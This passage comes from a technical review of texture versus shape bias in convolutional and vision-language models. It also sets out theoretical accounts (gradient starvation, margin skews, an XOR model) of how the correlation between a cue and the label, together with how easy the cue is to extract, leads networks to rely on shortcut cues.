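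In the table above, a BagNet scores 86.4% from small windows and a ResNet-50 scores 79.0% when only shape is reliable, but these figures don't isolate how predictive texture and shape are. The windows also contain colour and bits of contour, and stylisation blurs some shapes as well as replacing textures. More importantly, a network's accuracy reflects only the information it extracted, so it depends on how easy a cue is to extract as well as how predictive the cue is. People recognised silhouettes and line drawings of the 16 categories much better than the networks did, so the outlines held information that the networks did not use. Part of the gap may exist, however, because the networks were not trained on drawings.

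The answer probably also differs between classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network must use texture to distinguish breeds with similar bodies. A truck and a bird, however, differ as clearly in shape as in texture.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, propose a measure of the balance between shape and texture in a dataset, based on how similar each picture is to a copy with the fine detail smoothed away. Sketches score 0.999 out of a maximum of 1, and ImageNet photographs of dogs score 0.699. On the dogs, a network modified to favour shape reached 45.0% accuracy, against 71.5% for the ordinary version, so texture seems to help in identifying breeds.

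Their measure, however, is based on the images and not the labels, so it can show that a dataset is full of texture but not that texture is the better predictor. A collection of texture photographs scored 0.709, almost the same as the dogs, yet the two networks did about equally well on it (46.8% and 46.6%).

### Cropping, blurring and noise

If convolutional networks simply find texture easier to learn, they should struggle when the label depends on shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this on three sets of pictures in which shape and texture vary independently:

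- The style-transfer images described above.
- Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a small letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.
- Photographs overlaid with noise, fog or another distortion. The object counts as the shape and the type of distortion as the texture.

They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training pictures. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The Navon figures allow the fairest comparison, because both tasks use the same 26 letters. Both networks identified the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training for the large letter. They conclude that the texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet, not from the inductive biases of convolutional networks.

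The data matter more than the architecture, but the experiment with Navon figures does not rule out ease of extraction as a cause. In each run only one cue predicted the label, so the experiment did not test which of two predictive cues the networks would learn. A printed letter's outline also varies only in position and tilt, whereas a cat's outline changes whenever the cat moves. Shape could therefore be easy to extract from Navon figures but hard from photographs.

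Their experiments on cropping are more relevant to correlation. Developers usually train ImageNet networks on random crops. Each time the program uses a photograph, it cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the area and resizes it to the standard 224 by 224 pixels. If every percentage in that range is equally likely, 46% of crops show less than half of the photograph. A small crop of a cat may show the fur on its flank but not its outline.

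Hermann and colleagues hypothesised that random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue relative to texture. Shape has a lower predictivity in the crops that the network receives than in the full photographs, while the predictivity of texture stays much the same. When they trained on central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tried, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. Raising the minimum size of the random crops also reduced texture bias.

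This fits their hypothesis, but they did not measure how much cropping lowers the predictivity of shape. Cropping also enlarges whatever remains in the picture, so surface detail covers more pixels and may become easier to extract.

They then changed the colours of the training pictures, blurred the pictures and added noise. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's single best guess is correct.

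| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
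| + each alteration applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers matching the shape more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias did not come only from worse recognition of texture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points, as one would expect if texture is a useful cue there.

Blur and noise destroy some of the surface detail, so texture predicts the label less well in the altered pictures, and they also make the remaining detail harder to extract. The experiment shows that ordinary changes to the data can move a network from following texture to following shape, but it can't show which of these two effects was responsible.

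Changes to the architecture mattered less. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and replacing its convolutions with attention, a mechanism that weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered this to 20.2%. SimCLR, a method of training without labels, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels gave 40.4% when the researchers altered the pictures in the same way.

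A network can also extract a cue without using it much. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted simple linear classifiers to their internal responses to the style-transfer images. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, they could recover the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's answers mostly matched the texture. A failure to extract shape therefore can't explain AlexNet's preference for texture. Accuracy for shape fell in its later layers, which turn the extracted information into a label. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to recover than shape (80.9% against 66.2%).

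### The suppression test

Burgert and colleagues presented the best-known challenge to these findings at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They make three objections to the cue-conflict test:

- Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised parts of chairs.
- The texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up local evidence over all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class, and the area a cue covers may itself affect preference.
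- Observers answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Good evidence supports the objection about the background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and kept it inside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as it did from stylised training on the original images. The 2018 study included a similar control, with textures inside silhouettes on a white background, and the networks' texture bias was less pronounced there too.

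Kim and colleagues support the objection about mixed cues. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the style-transfer images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so people often can't tell what the texture is supposed to be. This may account for part of the human shape bias. The objection about icons is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict test with written labels, so the size of that effect is unknown.

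Their own test suppresses one cue at a time. They altered 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts its global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces while preserving strong edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

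| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, which alters the pictures in more varied ways and runs for longer, almost halved the accuracy lost when shuffling disrupted local shape.

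Both alterations were partial, so these figures don't show accuracy with texture or shape fully removed. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the fine surface variation, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A weaker alteration will usually reduce accuracy less, whatever the network relies on. Using 16 broad categories may also make texture look dispensable. When the researchers repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes, with exceptions including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

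*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, a reply from July 2026, tries to make the alterations equally strong. It compares blurring a picture with warping it along a grid, at settings estimated to do similar damage to the separation between categories. All five ImageNet networks in the study lost more accuracy from blurring, which is the opposite of the earlier ordering. The result therefore depends heavily on the strength and type of suppression. The reversal does not establish that the networks rely more on texture, because blurring also softens contours. Burgert and colleagues found that a typical blur removed about a third of the shape information.

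Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. For Geirhos and colleagues, a crowd of bottles is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so the outline of a single bottle would count as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues would therefore call a network that recognises small, bottle-shaped patches "texture-biased", while Burgert and colleagues would call it "reliant on local shape". Both groups agree that ResNet-50 does not need much of an object's overall arrangement, since it keeps 83% of its accuracy when the picture is in nine shuffled pieces.

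The suppression test also provides evidence about why networks rely on particular cues. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch, with the same basic recipe, on medical images and on satellite or aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour, except where the images were grey, and the aerial ones depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates differ largely in their surface patterns, so greater reliance on texture would be expected if networks adapt to the cues that predict the label. But the researchers did not measure how well each cue predicted the labels in any of these datasets.

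### Preference and reliance are different quantities

A simple model shows why a network can follow a cue in every conflict test and still not depend on it.

Suppose a network gives t points to the class that the texture indicates and s points to the class that the shape indicates. In an ordinary photograph, both cues indicate the same class, which gets t + s points. The network recognises the object only if this total exceeds some threshold. If t = 3 and s = 2, a network forced to choose between the two cues always chooses the class that the texture indicates.

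| Threshold | Texture removed (2 points left) | Shape removed (3 points left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recognised | recognised |
| 2.5 | not recognised | recognised |
| 4 | not recognised | not recognised |

In all three rows, the network always prefers texture. But with a threshold of 1 it depends on neither cue, because each is enough alone, and with a threshold of 4 it depends on both. The two tests agree only in the middle row. They can disagree because preference depends on which cue is stronger, while reliance on a cue depends on whether the remaining cues are strong enough without it.

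Real results from the two tests differ in the same way. In the conflict test, people have a shape bias of 95.9% and ResNet-50 has one of 22.1%. In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, performance drops most for both when local shape is disrupted and much less when texture is reduced, though ResNet-50 is more fragile. The two tests can't be measuring the same thing, so a low score on one does not refute a high score on the other.

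Kim and colleagues measure how well a network recognises each cue by itself. They built a set of 6,000 pictures covering ten classes that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They score a network by how high it ranks the correct label, then compute texture's share of the total score. A share of 0.5 means the network recognises both cues equally well. ResNet-50's share is 0.49, whereas its texture preference on the style-transfer images is 0.77. The 0.49 suggests that it can recognise clean shapes about as well as clean textures. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if shape and texture indicated different classes, because no picture in the set contains such a conflict.

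This distinction also affects how to interpret the rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% after stylised training. Doshi and colleagues tested networks on visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches in different arrangements, so that one shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A network scores on a pair only if it recognises both pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored on 16.7% of pairs, and BagNets on between 1% and 6%, close to the chance level of 1.2%. Stylised training greatly increased shape bias but made little or no difference to this score.

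Stylised training therefore seems to have made networks stop relying on texture without making them much better at recognising how an object's parts fit together. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, they often found small fragments instead of the whole object. Removing a cue's correlation with the label can evidently make a network stop using that cue without making it fully learn the intended one. The network may instead rely on another cue that predicts the label, such as medium-sized pieces of contour.

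### Newer vision and vision-language models

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision networks trained in the standard way still mostly follow texture on a new conflict set made from small ImageNet pictures, and that adding language guidance during training shifts them markedly towards shape.

Models trained on both pictures and text have a shape bias between those of the older networks and people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models on the original conflict images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* These models combine a vision network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Some of the best anagram solvers were also trained with text. Doshi and colleagues found that one such model, SigLIP, solved 77.8% of the pairs, while a network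 of similar design and almost equal ImageNet accuracy, trained only on labels, solved 23.6%.

Gavrikov and colleagues also changed a model's preference by rewording the prompt. The shape bias of one model ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while its accuracy changed little. The model's parameters and training data stayed the same, so the correlations in the training data alone don't determine the preference of such a model.

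*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) extends the method to seven other pairs or sets of cues. Its closest test to shape against texture uses pictures that take their coarse structure from one object and their fine detail from another. People followed the coarse structure 79.5% of the time. Among current models, InternVL3.5-8B did so 60.4% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8% and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%. When the name of one object was written across a picture of another, people named the pictured object 67.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 56.7% and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Models no longer share a typical preference that can be contrasted with the human one.

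Prompts worked very well for some of these cues and badly for others. An instruction to read the written word raised the share of answers that followed it to more than 98% in all four models that the researchers report in detail. An instruction to attend to coarse structure raised the share that followed coarse structure to only between 56% and 68%. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were also hard to decode from the vision network's output with a linear classifier. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the vision network, leaving its parameters unchanged. These inputs raised the preference for the chosen cue to between 87% and 99%, both for coarse versus fine structure and for foreground versus background. For these cues, the pictures contained the information, but the language model could not readily access it.

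## How training turns a correlation into reliance

Training changes a network's parameters to lower the loss, without ever computing the correlation between a cue and the label. The correlation can therefore affect the network's reliance on the cue only through those changes, which researchers can trace exactly in simple models. Results from these models support part of the standard account and show how the ease of extracting a cue also affects reliance.

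### The ideal learner

Suppose each input has several two-valued cues, coded +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label. Among cows, for example, a grassy background would say nothing about whether the horns are visible. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction as a sum, in which each cue has the weight

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The total is the natural logarithm of the odds that the label is +1. A cue with a predictivity of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with a predictivity of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and one that is right half the time has a weight of 0.

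When the 0.9 cue and the 0.8 cue disagree, the ideal learner follows the 0.9 cue. The odds favor that cue 9 to 4, so the learner is right in 69% of these conflicts. The standard account is strongest here, because a learner that uses only the statistics relies more on the more predictive cue.

Even this learner can go against its strongest cue. Two 0.8 cues that agree have a combined weight of 2.77, which is enough to override one 0.9 cue. Adding the weights relies on the independence assumption. If one cue is a copy of another, it adds no information, and the two should share a single weight.

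An ideal learner gives infinite weight to a cue that is always right, so it would ignore the grass if it could see the cows and camels clearly. If a network still relies on the grass, the cause must be how it extracts cues or how it learns.

### The first step of gradient descent

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is h, and the label y is either +1 or −1. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yh)). The product yh, called the margin, is positive when the model is right and grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.

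Let a cue enter the model as +α or −α. The amplitude α is a simple stand-in for ease of extraction, since a large or bright patch produces bigger inputs than a small or faint one. If all the weights start at zero, every output is zero and every example has the same influence on the first step. The gradient on the cue's weight then has size

α(2ρ − 1)/2.

A cue with ρ = 0.9 and α = 1 gets a gradient of 0.4. A cue with ρ = 0.8 and α = 2 gets 0.6, so its weight grows faster although it predicts the label less well.

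Correlation and amplitude enter this formula only as a product. A cue with a correlation of 0.8 and an amplitude of 1 gets the same first step as a cue with a correlation of 0.4 and an amplitude of 2. Early learning of a cue therefore isn't enough, alone, to determine which of the two was responsible.

Amplitude has an even larger effect on the model's output, because each cue contributes its weight times its amplitude. After one step, the two cues in the example contribute in the ratio 0.4 to 1.2, so the model follows the less predictive cue whenever they disagree.

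Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for a simplified model of very wide networks in which the intended cue is always right. Early in training, the shortcut dominates the output if its strength times its correlation with the label exceeds the strength of the intended cue. If the correlation is 0.8, as for grass in the cow example, the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended cue. During this period, the expected loss on examples where the shortcut is wrong is higher than before training. They deliberately do not define "strength" strictly, so the condition describes how strength and correlation combine but gives no way to check it on real photographs.

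### Why a linear model can recover

If none of the cues is perfect and there is plenty of data, the average logistic loss of a linear model has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point. At the minimum, each cue contributes its log-odds weight to the output. A cue's amplitude affects the path training takes but not this final contribution, because doubling the amplitude halves the weight the model needs.

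The table continues the example above with a learning rate of 0.5, using exact averages in place of a finite sample.

| Steps | Contribution of the cue with ρ = 0.9, α = 1 | Contribution of the cue with ρ = 0.8, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 13 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Limit | 2.20 | 1.39 |

For the first 12 steps, the model follows the less predictive cue whenever the two cues conflict, and its accuracy is 80%. From step 13, it follows the more predictive cue, and its accuracy rises to 90%. A larger gap in amplitude would delay this change, so a developer who stopped training early could get a model that relied mainly on the less predictive cue.

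In a network with hidden layers, the influence of a cue is a product of weights in successive layers, so the gradient on each weight depends on the size of the others. A cue that already has some influence can grow quickly, while one that starts near zero hardly moves. The loss may also have many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the path the weights take, so a cue that gains influence early can keep it.

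Training may also take no first step toward the intended cue. Suppose the label depends on whether two pixels match. Neither pixel alone correlates with the label, so the formula gives a gradient of zero for both, even though together they predict the label perfectly.

### Gradient starvation

A cue that the network learns first also slows the learning of the others. Under logistic loss, an example with margin m influences the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, and falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently from the first cue therefore contribute little to learning the other cues.

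The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a shortcut with predictivity ρ and an intended cue that is always right. If the model first learns the shortcut as well as it can without the intended cue, its margin is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) on examples where the shortcut is right and −log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) on examples where it is wrong. Examples where the shortcut is right then have an influence of 1 − ρ, and the others have an influence of ρ, so the gradient remaining on the intended cue, at amplitude 1, is 2ρ(1 − ρ).

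| Predictivity of the shortcut | Gradient left for the intended cue |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 |

So a strong correlation matters twice. It increases the first push towards the shortcut, and it later reduces the push towards everything else.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They found that when cues appear in different shares of a class, the most frequent cues slow the learning of the least frequent. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are weakly coupled, meaning that the same examples carry some of both.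 The proof covers two-class tasks and networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their parameters.

Their simplest demonstration used points arranged in a plane as two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. The vertical coordinate was as informative as before, but the network could now reach a low loss without it.

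Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence, because the correlations alone are enough to explain the network's failure. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour predicts the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on a test set in which colour pointed to the wrong label 90% of the time. But a quarter of the labels were also flipped at random, so shape predicts the label in only 75% of the training data, against 85% for colour. An ideal learner would give colour a weight of 1.73 and shape 1.10, and would therefore follow colour whenever the two conflict.

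CelebA's celebrity photographs make a better test, because hair colour is visible and nearly determines the label "blond" or "dark". Only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on outputs that stray from a chosen size, which stops the network from lowering its loss by making ever more confident predictions from one cue. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, and average accuracy fell to 91.6%. They tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, so the gain is better evidence that the network could extract hair colour from these photographs than of how well the method would work where nobody knows the shortcut.

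Hermann and colleagues rightly object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with ease of extraction. A feature in the theory is a direction in the network's response to the whole training set, and its strength depends on how many examples share it and how large it is in each. The theory explains why a strong cue suppresses a weak one, but it can't show how much of the strong cue's strength came from correlation.

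### Two skews in the data

Many shortcuts appear in tasks where the intended cue is easy to learn and perfectly predicts the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why even linear models rely on shortcuts in such tasks. They assumed that a linear rule using the intended cue always gives the correct label, and that the shortcut takes two values and is independent of the intended cue given the label. They found two causes, which they call statistical and geometric skews.

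The statistical skew depends on how long the model trains. When a perfect cue exists, the loss has no minimum, because the model can always reduce it by becoming more confident. The weight on the perfect cue keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of training time, while the shortcut keeps the influence it gained in the first steps. In the model used to analyse this skew, which has a close relative of the logistic loss, the shortcut's contribution to the output can rise to half its log-odds weight (a contribution of 1.10 at ρ = 0.9). Its share of the output then falls towards zero as 1/log t, where t is the training time. Halving the share it has after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

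One experiment isolated this cause in real networks. The control set contained two copies of each picture, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it, so the shortcut had no correlation with the label. A second set repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which raised the correlation to 0.82. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the control set. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on small photographs with a coloured line added.

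This is some of the clearest evidence that correlation by itself increases a network's reliance on a shortcut. Both training sets contained the same distinct pictures, with the same shortcut drawn the same way, so how easy the shortcut was to extract can't explain the difference.

The geometric skew remains even if training continues forever. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed for this grow with the number of examples, probably because larger sets contain more unusual examples. Fitting only the few examples where the shortcut fails therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting every example, so the max-margin solution uses the shortcut for the majority and the intended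 cue mainly for the exceptions.

Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using only the intended cue, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples the same way. In a simplified form of their theorem, the weight on a shortcut of amplitude 1 lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers the margin by at least 1.2. The margin may be only 1, so the reversal can cause a misclassification. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. As the correlation rises, there are fewer exceptions, so r shrinks and reliance increases. Consistent with this, when they raised the training correlation from none to perfect, a max-margin classifier's accuracy on digits with reversed colours fell steadily.

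With both skews, correlation helps cause reliance on the shortcut, but in a different way from the standard account. In all these tasks, the intended cue correlates with the label as strongly as possible, and the models still rely partly on the shortcut.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed a linear example of shortcut learning that more training does not fix, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each input has 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut with an amplitude of 10 and a predictivity of 0.9, the second equals the label exactly, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.1.

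After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. Its test accuracy was still below 40%. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30% of the rest.

The model again relies on the shortcut because training favours small weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1, while the perfect cue would need a weight of 1 to give the same margin. The shortcut misclassifies about 100 training examples, but the model can memorise most of these from the 298 random numbers in each example. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, so the model does worse than guessing on test examples where the shortcut is wrong.

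Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue when three conditions hold: the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, the inputs have enough noise dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's amplitude is large enough. The first condition concerns how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label, and the last concerns how easy the shortcut is to learn. The result holds even when the model does not have more parameters than examples, although many researchers had considered such an excess a main cause of shortcut learning. The result also limits the claim that linear models correct themselves, because they do so with unlimited data or without spare dimensions for memorising, but may not otherwise.

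As a remedy, the researchers propose loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples. In their linear task, which has fewer dimensions than examples, the only rule with exactly equal margins uses the perfect cue alone. They report that such losses reduce shortcut learning in neural networks on several image and language tasks.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon argue that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analyse a linear network trained with squared loss, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. The training data form clusters, such as photographs of waterbirds over water and of waterbirds over land. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction is π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's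 share of the examples and v is the average variance within clusters.

When the variance within each cluster is 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight 6.5 times that of a cluster with 5%. When the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2. So the majority has a disproportionate influence even without any preference for large margins, as long as the examples within a cluster differ.

The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' task, the perfect cue has the same value in every example of a class, so equal margins are possible. Real birds vary in size, pose and colour, so no rule will give them all the same margin. Controlling margins should therefore help most where the intended cue is very uniform.

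### The break-even point in wide networks

Few cues in real pictures take only two values. Hermann and colleagues analysed cues that vary continuously and derived a condition for when amplification makes up for lower predictivity. In their model, each cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The class separation μ determines the predictivity ρ, which is the share of the curve on the correct side of zero. A μ of 1.28 gives a ρ of 0.9, and a μ of 0.84 gives a ρ of 0.8. The network receives each cue multiplied by an amplification a, which has the same role as α above.

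Hermann and colleagues assume a network with one hidden layer, so wide that its parameters barely change during training. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which labels a new input according to its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, known as the neural tangent kernel. They define the network's sensitivity to a cue as how much a slight rescaling of that cue changes the shape of the learned function.

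They prove two results about sensitivity:

- In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two cues are always equal.
- In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, sensitivity is greater for the cue with the larger product aμ.

Under the second result, a cue with ρ = 0.8 needs 1.28/0.84, or about 1.52, times the amplification of a cue with ρ = 0.9 before the network becomes more sensitive to it. A cue with ρ = 0.6 would need about 5.1 times. Predictivity and amplification again appear as a product, so a large enough amplification can compensate for any deficit in predictivity unless the competing cue is never wrong.

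The figure of 1.52 is only a rough guide. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve and assumes that each class forms a tight cluster. Lim and colleagues call the clustering assumption risky for real data, and at ρ = 0.8 the two classes overlap heavily. In addition, the first eight derivatives are equal and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size.

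The result for linear networks is also weaker than it sounds. Under the same assumptions, the linear network can learn only one function, up to a scale factor. Rescaling a cue doesn't change the shape of that function, so both sensitivities are zero. But each cue's contribution to the function is proportional to a²μ, so the network would still follow a heavily amplified cue in many conflicts. The argument above about linear models' single lowest point is a better reason to expect little bias from them, and Hermann and colleagues did find them relatively unbiased in experiments.

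### A simple shortcut against a combination

The kernel results cover networks whose hidden units barely change, but real networks learn new features as they train. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a small network that does learn features through all of its training.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is a shortcut that equals the label with probability ρ. The rest are noise. The intended cue has a correlation of 1 with the label, but only when the first two numbers are combined, and no linear model can compute that combination. The shortcut has a lower correlation, but a model can read it directly from the third number.

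The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the training updates both layers on fresh batches of examples. Learning goes through three phases:

1. For a very short time, the units sort themselves out. Each unit has an incoming weight from the shortcut and an outgoing weight to the answer, and by the end of this phase the two have the same sign in every unit.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR cue also grow in proportion to their size, but the extra push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, so the shortcut has a large head start. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the shortcut on nearly all inputs.
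3. For the rest of training, the margins on the majority are large. Growth of the shortcut slows down, and growth of the XOR cue almost stops, because the gradient on it shrinks exponentially as those margins increase.

The main theorem covers near-perfect correlations, where the share of exceptions, 1 − ρ, is much smaller than 1/log d. With suitable width, batch size, learning rate and starting weights, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This remains true even after the network has trained for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

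In the theorem, the network relies almost exclusively on the shortcut, even though the XOR cue predicts the label slightly better. This is a counterexample to the idea that networks rank cues by correlation. Correlation still matters, because the proof that the XOR cue stays suppressed depends on exceptions to the shortcut being very rare. The first two phases occur at any fixed correlation.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence on what happens later in training at a fixed correlation. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank when exceptions were common enough, and several units learned the XOR cue after about 500 steps. The units had divided into separate groups for the shortcut and for XOR. The network kept the shortcut even when it classified both the majority and the exceptions correctly.

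They also analyse an idealised version with a single unit. Without the XOR cue, the margin due to the shortcut settles at log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the weight that the ideal learner would give the shortcut. The XOR cue then grows at a rate of 2ρ(1 − ρ) times that margin, where 2ρ(1 − ρ) is the gradient that the shortcut leaves for a perfect cue, as calculated above. The table uses their formula for when the XOR cue overtakes the shortcut and the network begins to classify the exceptions correctly. It assumes an initial XOR weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05.

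| Predictivity of the shortcut | Steps until the XOR cue overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 250 |
| 0.99 | about 1,200 |
| 0.999 | about 8,100 |

The formula ignores the other units and the effect of the growing XOR cue on the margins, so its numbers are not predictions for real networks. It is more credible that the network relies on the shortcut first because it is easier to extract, and that the strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label largely determines how long it stays ahead of the XOR cue.

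### Measured availability depends on correlation

All these models set amplitude and correlation separately, but in a trained network a researcher has to measure how easy a cue is to learn. Lim and colleagues measure this ease, or availability, from the network's kernel. The kernel has certain patterns across the training examples that the network learns fastest, and a cue is highly available if the labels it would assign line up with those patterns.

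In one test, the availability measure rose as expected when the researchers enlarged a shortcut patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. Availability also rose with correlation, which they interpret as a sign that a stronger spurious correlation makes a shortcut easier to learn.

Another interpretation is that the availability measure itself depends on correlation. For a linear kernel and inputs consisting only of two equally strong cues with correlation r, availability reduces to √((1 + r²)/2). This is 0.71 when the cues are uncorrelated and 0.91 when r is 0.8, even though neither cue has changed. When two cues usually agree, the network quickly learns the pattern they share, which has high variance, and slowly learns the pattern in which they differ, which has low variance. At r = 0.8, the shared pattern has nine times the variance of the other.

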